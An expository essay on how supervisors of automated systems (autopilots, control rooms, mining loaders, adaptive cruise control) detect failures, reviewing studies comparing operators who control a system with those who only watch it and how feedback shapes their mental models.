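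Adding the information is harder than it looks. An alarm for excessive wheel movement or a falling fuel level would deal only with the last accident. Norman concedes that any competent programmer could write one, but the next accident will involve another system and a slightly different anomaly. A machine that reports unusual compensation in general has to monitor its own monitoring, and needs a standard for what is usual. To detect the leak from tank 3, it would have to take into account that the crew had set the valves to draw fuel only from tank 2, and infer that tank 3 should not be losing any. Norman thought this called for a machine that could reason about the aircraft's systems, and in 1989 nobody knew how to build one that could do this in general. Even a machine that detected every discrepancy would need a way to report them without becoming a nuisance. Norman cited the usual method,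 a separate alarm with a fixed threshold on each instrument, as an example of what not to do, because it produced so many alarms and they were so unreliable.

Reporting that a controller is near its limit is easier than detecting the fuel discrepancy. A controller has access to its own output and limit, so it can report how close it is to that limit without diagnosing what has gone wrong. In the heater example, the alarm at 51 seconds would sound whether the cause was a leak, a broken pump or a cold day. It would also sound when nothing was wrong and the load was heavy. Even that false alarm would be somewhat useful, because a controller near its limit has little capacity left for whatever happens next. In the fuel case, no single reading was abnormal, since a falling level is normal in any tank that is feeding an engine.

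In *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), a talk about self-driving cars, Norman says the most critical information an automated car can give its driver is that it is nearing the limits of its ability. An airline crew at cruising altitude may have several minutes to sort out a problem after the automation stops working. Norman estimates that a driver has one or two seconds, so a warning that comes only when the automation has reached its limit is of little use.

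### The cues were in the cockpit

Although Norman's thesis is that feedback was missing, he concedes that none of his cases involved a lack of information in the technical sense. The autopilots moved the same wheels that the pilots use, and anyone could have looked at them. He writes that the feedback was "potentially available, but it was not attended to properly."

A narrower version of the thesis still holds. Feedback has to reach the supervisor, and a wheel that nobody looks at provides none. The cockpits lacked something to draw the crew's attention to the wheel. This changes what a designer should do. Adding a display would help if the information had been missing, but if it was present and unnoticed, another display may go unnoticed too. The crew of Flight 006 overlooked a steep bank shown on one of the main instruments in front of them.

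The accident report also complicates Norman's thought experiment. Flight 006's first officer did tell the captain that the airspeed was falling, and later that the plane was banking right. He made the second remark only when the captain was already disconnecting the autopilot, because until then he had been busy with the radio. He could not have said that he was correcting more and more, since the autopilot was making the corrections. The imaginary first officer differs from the autopilot in two ways. He talks, and he is a person flying by hand who feels the wheel getting harder to hold. Norman assumes that the talking makes the difference, but the thought experiment can't show this because it changes both at once. He wrote that he planned a formal experiment on the question.

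The NTSB emphasized manual control. It thought that the captain would probably have noticed the growing imbalance if he had disconnected the autopilot when the trouble began, because he would have had to make the corrections himself. It also disagreed with Norman, who writes that when the autopilot reached its limit, the crew did not have enough time to find the cause and act. The NTSB counted more than three minutes between the engine's loss of thrust and the loss of control, and judged that to be more than enough. They disagree partly because they are measuring different intervals. For most of the NTSB's three minutes, the autopilot was making the airplane look fine.

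### Leaving the factory floor

On a steep hill, a driver using cruise control sees a steady speed but can hear the engine straining. Noise, vibration and heat often change with how hard a machine is working, so they can reveal effort that a well-controlled output hides. Because nobody designed these cues as displays, people planning a control room are unlikely to notice that they are missing.

Norman takes his example from the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff, author of *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Operators in a paper mill used to walk the floor, where they could smell, hear and feel the process. After the mill modernized, they sat above the floor in a quiet, air-conditioned space behind glass, and their meters did not give them the same information. Zuboff studied three paper mills, as well as offices and other workplaces, according to *Computer transformations in the world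 of workers*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of her book.

Another review, *I wouldn't bank on IT*, describes a "crisis of trust" among the pulp mill workers, who wondered what the symbols on their screens meant and what pressing a button did. The light at Three Mile Island shows that their doubts were reasonable. The workers used closed-circuit television to watch the floors they had once walked, and they learned to picture what the symbols stood for. One engineer explained that a dash on the screen had to call to mind a room 25 feet square and 24 feet high, full of pulp. Operators at one mill later found good uses for the new data, so the move to the control room had some benefit. People who had worked on the floor could also draw on their memory of it, which a newly hired operator would not have.

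Mining is now going through a similar change. The Sustainable Minerals Institute's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) counts 1,070 autonomous haul trucks operating worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. The worldwide total was 39 percent higher than a year earlier. At an Australian underground mine that researchers visited in February 2024, operators in a control room supervise automated loaders, the machines that scoop up and carry broken rock. Their screens show camera views, machine readings and visual alerts. There are no audible alarms, and the operators can't hear the loaders or feel them vibrate. They also had trouble keeping the tires from slipping because they couldn't see the road clearly, so the mine added a rear camera to help. Dust gets on the cameras, and the Wi-Fi dropped out frequently during the visit.

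The operators made up for some of this by talking to colleagues, particularly at shift handovers, but these varied in quality. The evidence from the mine consists of ten interviews, five of them with control room operators, and three days of observation. It shows which cues the operators lost and which ones they wished they still had. Nobody measured whether they noticed faults later than a driver in the loader would have.

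## Do people who control a system notice failures sooner than people who watch it?

The NTSB thought the captain of Flight 006 would probably have noticed the growing imbalance if he had been flying by hand. Researchers have been testing this idea since the 1960s by having people detect faults in a system they either control or only watch. In some experiments the controllers noticed sooner, and in others the watchers did.

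### Noticing a failure as a comparison

To notice a failure, a person needs an expectation of how the system normally behaves and some information about what it is doing now. *The Adaptive Response of the Human Controller to Sudden Changes* (Miller and Elkind, 1967) presents an early model in which people controlling a simple system detect a sudden change in its response by comparing what they observe with what they expect.

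Gai and Curry (1977), in *Failure detection by pilots during automatic landing*, modeled how a pilot watching the instruments detects a failure. In their model, the pilot first compares each reading with a predicted one, then adds up the differences until the total is too large to dismiss. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, reports that Gai and Curry tested two pilots, who detected large instrument errors sooner than small ones.

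This model also explains why better expectations should speed up detection. Take the operator with scale in the steam pipes, who opens the valve by 10 percent, expects 20 degrees and gets 17. If cold batches and other disturbances typically shift the result by 3 degrees either way, one shortfall of 3 degrees proves nothing. After $n$ such moves, however, the shortfalls add up to about $3n$ degrees, while the random shifts partly cancel and typically add up to only about $3\sqrt{n}$. More generally, if the average shortfall is $m$, the typical random shift is $s$, and the operator waits until the total shortfall is $c$ times the typical random total, the number of moves needed is

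$$n = \left(\frac{cs}{m}\right)^2$$

With $c = 3$, the operator needs nine moves. Someone who watches only the thermometer, without knowing how far the operator opened the valve each time, has to accept a wider range of temperatures as normal. If that doubles $s$ to 6 degrees, the watcher needs 36 moves. Either person could use a smaller $c$ to answer sooner, but would raise more false alarms.

### What controlling adds, and what it costs

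Kaber and colleagues cite a textbook by Christopher Wickens for the claim about open-loop performance. His paper *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977) gives two reasons why a controller might do better than a watcher. One is that controllers have response feedback, because they know the command they have just given and can compare it with the result. A watcher who sees the system move can't easily tell whether the controller or a disturbance moved it.

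The other is that controllers can feel their own corrections. Through proprioception, the sense of limb position and movement, a controller can notice that the hand is working harder than usual, much as Norman's imaginary first officer notices that he is correcting more and more.

But when controllers adapt well to a fault, their corrections mask it from them, as an autopilot's corrections mask a fault from its crew. The remaining signs are the feel of their own hand movements and how the system responds to them. Wickens and Kessel cite research suggesting that people are less sensitive to proprioception than to vision, especially when the two conflict. They also mention an earlier researcher's anecdotes about people who adapted to a change without ever noticing it.

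Controlling also takes attention that a watcher could spend looking for faults. Watchers may lose this advantage when both have another job to do, because people tend to protect a demanding task and neglect an easy one, and watching is easier than controlling.

### Five student pilots

Wickens and Kessel tested these ideas in an experiment, published in 1979, with five male students taking flight training. In one condition, each student used a joystick to keep a cursor on a target that moved in two dimensions on a small screen, while random disturbances pushed the cursor about. In the other, a simulated autopilot moved the cursor and the student only watched. The researchers adjusted the autopilot's reaction delay for each student so that it tracked the target about as accurately as the student did. The autopilot did not adapt to failures.

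A failure was a sudden change in the way the cursor responded to the control. If $u$ is how far the controller has pushed the stick, the cursor's velocity in each direction is, up to a scale factor,

$$v = (1-a)\,u + a\int u\,dt$$

Normally $a$ was 0.3, and a failure raised it to 0.9. Suppose a student holds the stick one unit to the right for one second and then centers it. The cursor keeps drifting right, at 0.3 units per second if the system is normal and at 0.9 if it has failed. To stop it, the student has to push the stick to the left, and much more so after a failure. The computer introduced failures only when the cursor was close to the target, so that a sudden jump wouldn't reveal them.

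Each trial lasted 150 seconds and contained four to six failures. Students pulled a trigger when they noticed one. If they did not respond within six seconds, the system returned to normal and the failure counted as a miss. In some trials they also had to use the other hand to keep a second, unstable cursor centered, at an easy or a hard setting. After two days of practice, every student faced 30 failures in each of the six conditions.

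All five students were faster on average when they were controlling. Wickens and Kessel describe them as only slightly less accurate, but the students' average hit rates, meaning the share of failures they caught within six seconds, differ by more than that suggests:

| | Controlling | Watching |
|---|---|---|
| No second task | 48% | 69% |
| Easy second task | 40% | 64% |
| Hard second task | 35% | 52% |

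The gap looks smaller in Wickens and Kessel's measure of accuracy because that measure also accounts for false alarms. Without a second task, students gave false alarms in about 14 percent of the fault-free intervals when watching and 12 percent when controlling. Still, a supervisor whose job is to catch faults would care about missing half of them. The average detection time includes only the failures students caught, so it leaves out those misses. When controlling, students tended either to catch a failure quickly or to miss it.

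Adding the second task made detection worse in both conditions. Its hard setting lowered hit rates further, but students also responded slightly faster, so Wickens and Kessel did not count this as a clear decline. The controllers' lead in speed did not change as the workload rose. Wickens and Kessel's earlier conference version (1977) had found that the controllers' advantage grew with workload, but it had only three participants, and findings about workload from so few people deserve little confidence.

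### Did the feel of the stick explain the speed?

Wickens and Kessel analyzed recordings of the students' movements to find out what the students were responding to. On average, the gap between cursor and target widened after a failure in both conditions, but less when a student was controlling. Students who were controlling also began to move the stick faster before they reported the failure. They were evidently adapting to it, and they could have felt themselves doing so.

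The researchers then tried to predict how long each detection took from measurements made just after the failure. For watchers, the best predictor was the size of the gap 0.6 seconds after the failure. For controllers, the best was the size of the gap at 1.2 seconds, and the second best was the speed of the stick at 0.6 seconds. Detection tended to be faster when the stick was moving faster, as the explanation requires, but the link was weak, with a partial correlation of −0.17 after accounting for the other predictors. The three predictors chosen for controllers together accounted for only about 27 percent of the variation in detection time.

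The timing of the detections is better evidence. Wickens and Kessel plotted the running total of failures detected in the six seconds after onset. The controllers' curve rose steeply until soon after the first second and then more slowly, while the watchers' curve had no such bend. Wickens and Kessel suggest that the feel of the new corrections produced a burst of early detections, and that this cue then faded, perhaps because people quickly forget how the normal corrections felt. By then the controllers had also reduced the error on the screen, so they had less to see than the watchers. This would explain why the controllers were fast but missed so many failures.

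A later experiment by the same two researchers casts some doubt on this explanation. According to Gawron, they expected a joystick that moved freely to make failures harder to detect than one that resisted the hand, but it did not. People can still feel the position and movement of their hand on a free-moving stick, so the result is evidence against force as the essential cue but does not rule out other kinds of feel. People may also rely on knowing how they just meant to move their hand.

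Experiments with other second tasks fit the view that controllers and watchers use different evidence. Gawron reports that Wickens and Kessel found in 1980 that mental arithmetic harmed detection by watchers, while a second tracking task harmed detection by controllers. Micalizzi (1981), in *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*, combined a failure-detection task with a memory test. The tasks competed when the memory test demanded more perception, but showed no sign of competing when it demanded a more difficult response.

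### When watchers do better

The experiment with student pilots was meant to settle a conflict between earlier results. In a 1969 study by Young, people had to detect sudden changes in how a system responded. According to Wickens and Kessel, those who watched the system took two to five times as long as those who controlled it.

Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, found instead that pilots noticed failures sooner when they were watching than when they were controlling. According to Gawron's review, fifteen professional pilots made simulated landings with no visibility and varying wind. They controlled the plane's sideways path, its up-and-down path, both, or neither by hand. They noticed a failure significantly faster when the autopilot was controlling the affected direction, and they missed failures only in a direction they were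 controlling by hand.

Ephrath and Young later studied the question together in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* (1981). The experiments differ in at least two ways that could explain the conflict. The third row of this table relies partly on Wickens and Kessel's description of an earlier report by Ephrath.

| Experiment | Failure | What watchers saw | Who noticed sooner |
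|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Sudden change in the system's response | A person controlling, who could adapt | Controllers |
| Wickens and Kessel | Sudden change in the system's response | An autopilot that did not adapt | Controllers, but watchers missed fewer |
| Ephrath and Curry | Gradual drift off the flight path | An autopilot that did not adapt | Watchers |

When the system starts to respond differently, the controller has to learn a new way of moving the stick and can feel the change. A plane that drifts slowly to one side needs only a little more of the usual correction. Wickens and Kessel therefore think the pilots in Ephrath's study got little or no information about the failures from their hand movements.

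The comparison also depends on what the watchers could see. Young's watchers were in the worst position, because another person's corrections could hide the change on the display and the watchers couldn't feel those corrections. An autopilot that doesn't adapt leaves the error on the screen. Many real autopilots mask faults, as the one on Flight 006 did, so an experiment with an autopilot that doesn't adapt may make watching look more effective than it is in a cockpit.

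The studies also differ in workload, since landing a plane in gusty wind is harder than following a target on a screen. Ephrath at first attributed the watchers' advantage largely to their lighter workload. But when he and Curry separated the effect of workload from that of the pilot's role, whether the pilot was controlling or watching still had the dominant effect. Wickens and Kessel's second task also didn't make the controllers slower than the watchers. Workload probably contributes to the conflicting results, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause.

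Researchers have proposed rules to explain these results. Micalizzi quotes a 1976 model by Curry and Ephrath which predicts that watchers will notice failures sooner if controlling takes a lot of attention, if the controller adapts slowly, or if the fault is hard to distinguish from ordinary noise in the controller's signals. Rouse proposed in 1981 that controlling helps if it provides cues to the failure and leaves the person enough capacity to use them. Both rules are sensible, but Curry, Ephrath and Rouse already knew some of the results they were trying to explain. The experiments also differed in their participants, displays and tasks, so nobody can isolate one cause by comparing them.

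Some failures are hard for watchers to notice because they produce little to see. An autopilot that stops working, for example, shows no sign of failure until something disturbs the plane. Gawron describes a 1968 study of simulated landing approaches in which pilots missed 39 of 216 failures of this kind, but only 5 of 216 failures in which the autopilot slowly steered the plane off course.

The feel of a joystick probably can't explain every advantage of doing a task by hand. In research by Parasuraman and colleagues that Gawron summarizes, people managed fuel and tracked a target alongside an engine-status task. They detected 70 percent of engine malfunctions when they did the engine task by hand and fewer than 40 percent when automation did it. Pilots detected fewer than 60 percent. People also caught fewer automation failures when the automation was more reliable, which suggests that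 trust affects how closely they watch.

### Skill transfers in one direction

In the first experiment, every student both controlled and watched, so anything they learned about the system while controlling could have helped them when they watched. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, separated the two kinds of experience by dividing eighteen male university students into three groups of six. One group controlled the system for three days and then watched it for three, another did the reverse, and a third, for comparison, watched on all six days. An earlier conference paper, Kessel and Wickens's *The Internal Model*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

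This time the controllers were both faster and more accurate. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, their lead was about five times as large as in the first experiment. The watchers did about as well as before, so the lead grew because the controllers did better. Kessel and Wickens suggest that the students in the first experiment came to rely on visual cues while watching and kept relying on them while controlling, when the feel of the stick would have been more useful.

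Students who had first controlled the system were better at watching it than students who were new to the experiment. Familiarity with the laboratory probably doesn't explain this, because the group that only watched did not improve in its second three days. Students who had started by watching had a small advantage on their first day of controlling, but it disappeared by the second day, and Kessel and Wickens found no statistically significant transfer from watching to controlling.

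These results come from small groups. The benefit of having controlled first was only narrowly statistically significant (p < 0.05), and a comparison between two groups of six could easily miss a modest benefit of having watched first. According to the published paper, watchers who had controlled the system relied on different cues from those who hadn't, so people seem to learn something about the system from controlling it that they don't learn from watching.

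### Twenty airline pilots

Tracking a cursor is very different from flying, and the failures in these experiments were frequent and expected. Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, tested this question with 20 licensed airline and commercial pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-propeller plane. In one scenario, the left engine gradually lost power over a minute. In another, ice buildup slowly pitched the plane upward. Each pilot met both problems once while flying by hand and once with the autopilot on. The researchers told the pilots that the purpose was to evaluate the simulator's realism and mixed in four other flights so that the problems would be harder to recognize.

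Pilots noticed the engine failure about as quickly when flying by hand (20.8 seconds on average) as with the autopilot on (20.4 seconds). They noticed the ice sooner by hand, after 69.8 seconds rather than 77.7, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058).

The cues the pilots mentioned help to explain this. With the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 first noticed the engine failure from the manifold pressure gauge. They had time to look at the gauges, so they didn't need to feel the plane pulling to one side. No gauge showed the ice. Its main sign was in the control column. A pilot flying by hand had to keep pushing or trimming the nose down, while the autopilot moved the column forward itself. Eight of the 20 pilots on autopilot noticed nothing until the plane began to stall.

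Two of the pilots who flew by hand also noticed the ice only when the plane began to stall. The researchers think these pilots had been correcting for the ice without realizing it, which is the self-masking that Wickens and Kessel had warned about.

While monitoring the autopilot during the icing, 13 pilots kept their hands on the control column and seven did not. Two of the 13 didn't notice the ice until the stall, compared with six of the seven. On average, those holding the column noticed 23 seconds sooner, a much larger difference than the eight seconds between flying by hand and using the autopilot. But the researchers don't report telling anyone where to put their hands, and pilots who hold the column may be more careful, so the 23 seconds may not all be due to touch.

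Touch didn't help pilots notice the engine failure. Thirteen pilots also had their hands on the column during this failure, and the autopilot was turning the column up to 30 degrees to the right, but none of them said this movement first alerted them. Most may have seen the gauge before the column had moved far.

A watcher can use this cue only if the column moves when the autopilot steers. Van den Eijkel and colleagues say that most current aircraft have controls that move with the autopilot, but that newer models are switching to controls that stay still. Their results may not fully apply to airliners. The pilots were in an unfamiliar type of plane, they were probably more alert than on a routine flight, and both problems would have set off warnings in a passenger jet.

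### Letting the watcher feel the commands

If controllers benefit from knowing their own commands, a designer might give that information to watchers. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, explain how it could help. Suppose that an operator moves a joystick in proportion to the gap between a target at position $r$ and a cursor at position $y$. Ignoring reaction time, the command is $u = K(r-y)$, so a watcher who knows $u$ and $K$ can work out the target's position:

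$$r = y + \frac{u}{K}$$

For example, if the cursor is at 10 and the operator has pushed the stick as far as usual for a gap of 3, the target must be near 13. Without knowing the stick command, the watcher's best guess is the cursor's position, which always lags behind the target. In a simulation that included a reaction delay, using the command cut the typical error in the estimated target position by about 30 percent.

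Gilbert and colleagues then tested ten people, who watched a cursor and three moving targets and had to keep reporting which target an operator was following as the operator switched between them. The participants either felt the operator's commands by resting a hand on a joystick that moved with the operator's, saw that joystick move, or received neither cue.

| | Time on the correct target | Delay in noticing a switch |
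|---|---|---|
| No access to the command | 86.6% | 0.61 s |
| Seeing the joystick move | 84.7% | 0.56 s |
| Feeling the joystick move | 88.3% | 0.49 s |

People were significantly more accurate when they felt the command than when they saw it. The difference between feeling the command and having no access to it was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that adding touch is better than adding nothing. Participants said they ignored the sight of the moving joystick or found it distracting. This is a reason to doubt that another visual cue will help a supervisor who already has a lot to watch.

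The comparison also favored touch, because participants had practiced the task holding the joystick but not just watching it. A person played the part of the automation, and tracked the target less accurately when the two joysticks were connected. Identifying a target is also different from detecting a failure, although a supervisor needs to know what the automation is trying to do to recognize that it is doing the wrong thing. A more direct test would be to tell some pilots to hold the column and others to let go, and then introduce a fault.

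## How does feedback shape a supervisor's mental model?

In Kessel and Wickens's experiment, students who had controlled a system were later better at watching it than students who were new to it. Controlling it evidently improved their mental models. To see how it could, we have to look at how people learn what a system does and what they can't learn by watching it work well.

### The learning cycle

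People learn about a system by predicting what it will do, acting or observing, and revising their mental model if the result differs from the prediction. When the steam valve operator expects a rise of 20 degrees and gets 17, lowering the estimated gain from 2 degrees per percent to 1.7 would match the result. But a single shortfall may be due to chance, so lowering the estimate only to 1.9 and trying again makes the operator less likely to be misled, though it is slower.

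Norman writes that people build their mental models of a system entirely from its "system image", the information they get from the system, its surroundings and the instructions. This slightly overstates the case, because people also bring knowledge from other machines. But the designers' understanding of an autopilot doesn't help a pilot unless the manual, the training or the displays convey it. Norman argues that once someone has sent a command to an automated machine, feedback is the only way to update their mental model.

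The system image also limits which situations a person can tell apart. An operator can distinguish two situations only if they differ in something she can observe or remembers observing. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) gives the example of a car with a warning light for low brake fluid. While the light is off, the driver knows that the fluid is above the critical level, but not whether it is leaking. If the light might be broken, the driver doesn't even know that the fluid is above the critical level.

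State feedback and response feedback add different knowledge to a supervisor's mental model. A driver using cruise control learns from state feedback which conditions usually occur together, for example that the car holds 100 km/h on most hills. Response feedback shows what a particular command does, such as how quickly the car slows when the driver switches the cruise control off. The driver can't learn this from driving at a steady 100 km/h, however long the drive.

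### Why watching can leave a model undetermined

Suppose a system has drifted $x$ units from its normal state, and the automation applies a command $u$ to bring it back. One step later,

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + b\,u(t)$$

Here $a$ is the share of the deviation that would remain if nobody did anything, and $b$ is how strongly the system responds to commands. If $a$ is less than 1, the system settles by itself. If $a$ is more than 1, the deviation grows until someone or something corrects it.

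The automation always sets $u = -0.5x$, so

$$x(t+1) = (a - 0.5b)\,x(t)$$

A supervisor who sees the deviation halve at every step can conclude that $a - 0.5b = 0.5$. But many pairs of numbers satisfy that equation, including $a = 0.8$ with $b = 0.6$, and $a = 1.1$ with $b = 1.2$. In this table, the automation disconnects at step 3:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
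| $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.6$ | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| $a = 1.1$, $b = 1.2$ | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Until the disconnection, the two systems look identical. Afterward, one settles and the other runs away.

Displaying the automation's commands wouldn't help, because they are −8, −4 and −2 in both cases and the supervisor could have worked them out from the deviation. More experience wouldn't help either. If a gust of wind pushes both systems 10 units off course, the automation again halves the deviation at every step in both. A supervisor with the wrong pair of numbers in mind will predict every step correctly for years, and so will have no reason to revise the model.

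What breaks the tie is a command that departs from the usual rule. If the deviation is 4 and the supervisor holds the command at zero for one step, the next reading is either 3.2 or 4.4. Changing the automation's settings also works. If it corrects with $u = -0.25x$ instead, the deviation shrinks to 65 percent of its previous size in one system and to 80 percent in the other. A supervisor who sees 65 percent now has two equations,

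$$a - 0.5b = 0.5, \qquad a - 0.25b = 0.65$$

and only $a = 0.8$ with $b = 0.6$ satisfies both. Even a new target is enough. If the supervisor asks for a value of 10 and the automation responds with $u = -0.5(x - 10)$, the first system settles at 6 and the second at 12.

Periods of manual control also usually let a supervisor distinguish between models that fit the observations equally well, because people vary their commands, if only by accident. A person who copied the automation's rule exactly would learn no more than someone who only watched. Varying their commands may be one reason Kessel and Wickens's students benefited from having controlled the system, although the experiment didn't test that.

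Trying out commands is risky because nobody should leave the second system alone for long. It is safer in a simulator, or while the deviation is small and there is time to correct it. The supervisor could also get the missing information from the instructions, for example by reading in a manual that the system is unstable without its controller.

### What an explanation adds

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested how much such an explanation helps. Forty people learned to make a light flash on a panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two buttons and four indicator lights. Half first learned a story about how the panel worked, borrowed from *Star Trek*. In the story, the panel controlled a starship's phasers, and power flowed through a booster into two accumulators, either of which could fire the phasers. The other half got no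 explanation. Both groups then received the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions, and took three tests without feedback, the last a week later.

| | With explanation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average training time per procedure | 194 s | 270 s |
| Correct responses, all tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses, one week later | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts used when available, one week later | 48% | 16% |

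The researchers had built needless steps into some procedures. For example, people learned to keep trying to fire the phasers even when a light had stayed off, which meant firing was impossible. Those who knew what the light meant were much more likely to skip the needless steps.

The explanation took an average of 1,141 seconds to learn and saved about 760 seconds of training, so it didn't save time overall. It also didn't help with one malfunction, in which the main accumulator worked but the phasers were broken. A light showed that the accumulator was fine, so there was no point in trying the other one, but most people in both groups tried it anyway. A week later, only 11 percent of those with the explanation and 21 percent of those without it handled this case correctly. People with the explanation were more likely to conclude, without pressing the button to check, that the phasers couldn't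 fire. That mistake made up 28 percent of their errors, compared with 5 percent in the other group. A mental model can thus lead people to trust an inference when they should get response feedback.

In a second experiment, ten people had to discover the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. Four of the five without the explanation averaged 26 actions to make the light flash for the first time. The five with the explanation averaged 7.4, close to the seven required by the shortest version of the procedure they found. On their first run through the malfunctions, people without the explanation averaged 23 actions per problem and those with it averaged nine. By the final run, both groups needed about eight, although three of the five without the explanation ran out of time before the experimenter judged their performance stable.

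Both groups learned to operate the panel from response feedback, but the explanation greatly reduced trial and error. Extra trials on a toy panel only take time. The supervisor of a chemical plant can't press buttons at random to see what happens, so an explanation is more useful there.

Kieras concludes in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* that information about a device helps when people can use it to infer the exact steps for operating the device, and that the device's overall function and underlying principles are not important for this purpose. For the two-parameter system, telling the supervisor that the deviation grows by a tenth at every step without the automation would be more useful than explaining control theory.

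### What experienced pilots didn't know

Airline pilots get far more training than Kieras and Bovair's participants, and then spend years using the equipment. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how well pilots understood the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. Pilots use this computer to plan a route and have the plane fly it automatically. Each of its many modes controls the plane's speed, heading or altitude in a different way. The system can also change mode without a command from the pilot, for instance when the plane reaches a target altitude or its speed goes out of range.

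In a survey, 135 pilots at one airline described occasions when the system had surprised them and features they didn't understand. They made 28 reports about mode changes that nobody had commanded and 38 about the logic of vertical navigation, the mode that automatically follows a planned climb or descent. One crew leveled off lower than planned without updating the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the plane stayed level and its airspeed fell from 280 knots to 190. By the time the pilots had worked out why and started the descent themselves, the plane was too high. The computer then took it down at 6,000 feet a minute, and the airspeed rose to the maximum allowed.

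Another 54 reports concerned entries that the computer rejected. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, so a format that worked on one plane could fail on another. The computer displayed "Invalid Entry", so the pilots knew that their command had failed but not how to correct it. This is a kind of response feedback, but it does little to help pilots revise their mental model.

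Only 15 percent of the pilots who received the survey replied, and people can't report gaps in their knowledge that they haven't discovered. Sarter and Woods therefore had 20 volunteers fly for an hour in a training simulator. Fourteen had flown highly automated planes for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training for the 737-300. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route.

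The pilots did much worse on an unusual event. Just before takeoff, Sarter and Woods asked them how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttles push the engines toward takeoff power, so if a pilot only pulls the throttles back, they may move forward again. The pilot has to disconnect the automation first. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step, and one of the four who included it didn't know why it was necessary. Only three could name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode once the plane had locked onto the radio beams that guide it to the runway, and seven couldn't name any. In a real flight, they might need to leave this mode within seconds to avoid another plane.

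Experience made a major difference on only three tasks. For example, all 14 experienced pilots could program an unplanned descent to avoid other traffic, but only one of the six trainees could. Pilots probably learn this because air traffic controllers ask for such descents, and the plane's response shows whether the programming was right. Pilots rarely, if ever, abort a takeoff at 40 knots, so they can fly successfully for a thousand hours without discovering that they are wrong about the throttles. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant remarked after the simulation.

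Sarter and Woods suggest that weak feedback and gaps in the mental model sustain each other. Pilots who can't easily see what the automation is doing find it hard to correct their models and don't learn to read the available signs. When the system becomes confusing, they switch to a few simpler modes they know well. This is sensible in the moment, but they miss a chance to learn. In the simulator, the radio beam for the descent failed, and the display showed this by removing some of its markings. Some pilots took several minutes to realize that anything had happened, although they were looking at the display.

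These results show that the gaps existed but not how much poor feedback contributed to them. No pilots flew with a better display for comparison, and Sarter and Woods also criticize the training. Pilots also may not do what they say they would. Some said they could have held the throttles back by hand, but Sarter and Woods doubt that pilots who didn't expect the throttles to move would have done so.

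### Limits that drivers never meet

Drivers usually learn about automation with much less instruction. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed but slows the car when needed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver has to know when to take over.

The dissertation *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* describes an experiment on how drivers' first impressions of adaptive cruise control change with use. Fifty-one people drove the same 56 km of highway in a simulator three times over six weeks. They all used the same system but had read different descriptions of it. One description was correct, another left out the system's problems, and the third included problems that never occurred. With use, the other two groups' mental models became more like those of the correctly informed group.

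So feedback corrected the models, but some drivers had to learn about a problem by running into it. Participants worked on a visual task during the drives, and the researchers treated the amount of the task each driver did as a sign of whether that driver expected trouble. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task when a difficult situation was developing. Drivers who hadn't been told about the problems cut back only after encountering them once, and their trust in the system fell from drive to drive. Trust rose among correctly informed drivers, even though they encountered the same problems.

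The drivers who had read about imaginary problems gradually dropped them from their mental models. In the simulator that was correct, since the problems didn't exist. But Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, found that drivers also tended to drop real limits they had read about but not experienced. Fifteen new users read the owner's manual and then drove a car with adaptive cruise control along the same route ten times in two months. Their learning and trust leveled off at a high level after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours.

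Drivers can't learn from experience alone whether a limit is imaginary or merely rare. If each drive has a 1 in 50 chance of including a situation the sensors can't handle, the chance of not meeting it in ten drives is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82 percent. Most drivers would have the same evidence after ten drives as if the limit didn't exist. Repeating one route makes this worse, because the route may not include a bend too sharp for the sensors. Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of the limits from time to time.

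Other research suggests that these gaps are common and important. AAA's *Fact Sheet Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) covers a study of 39 people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. It notes that knowledge of limitations is often the weaker part of drivers' mental models, but the more important part in unusual situations. Salehi et al. (2025) interviewed people about Tesla's Autopilot, which also steers, and found that most early mental models matched the system but that some people misunderstood its limitations in city driving.

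*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that drivers' mental models influenced how they reacted when the system failed, while their trust in it had no effect. Their models became more accurate after the failure. This is how feedback should work, but the road is a bad place to experience a first failure. Telling drivers about a system's functions and limits beforehand can teach them some of the same things. *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety), a study of 78 drivers, found that a modest amount of such information was enough to produce large differences between groups in both mental models and performance.

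### Scores and unaided performance

Unlike the feedback discussed so far, performance feedback is about the person rather than the system. According to the guidance hypothesis in motor learning research, a score after every attempt helps learners do well in practice because it tells them what to correct. But they may come to depend on the score and not learn to detect their own errors, so their performance suffers when the scores stop.

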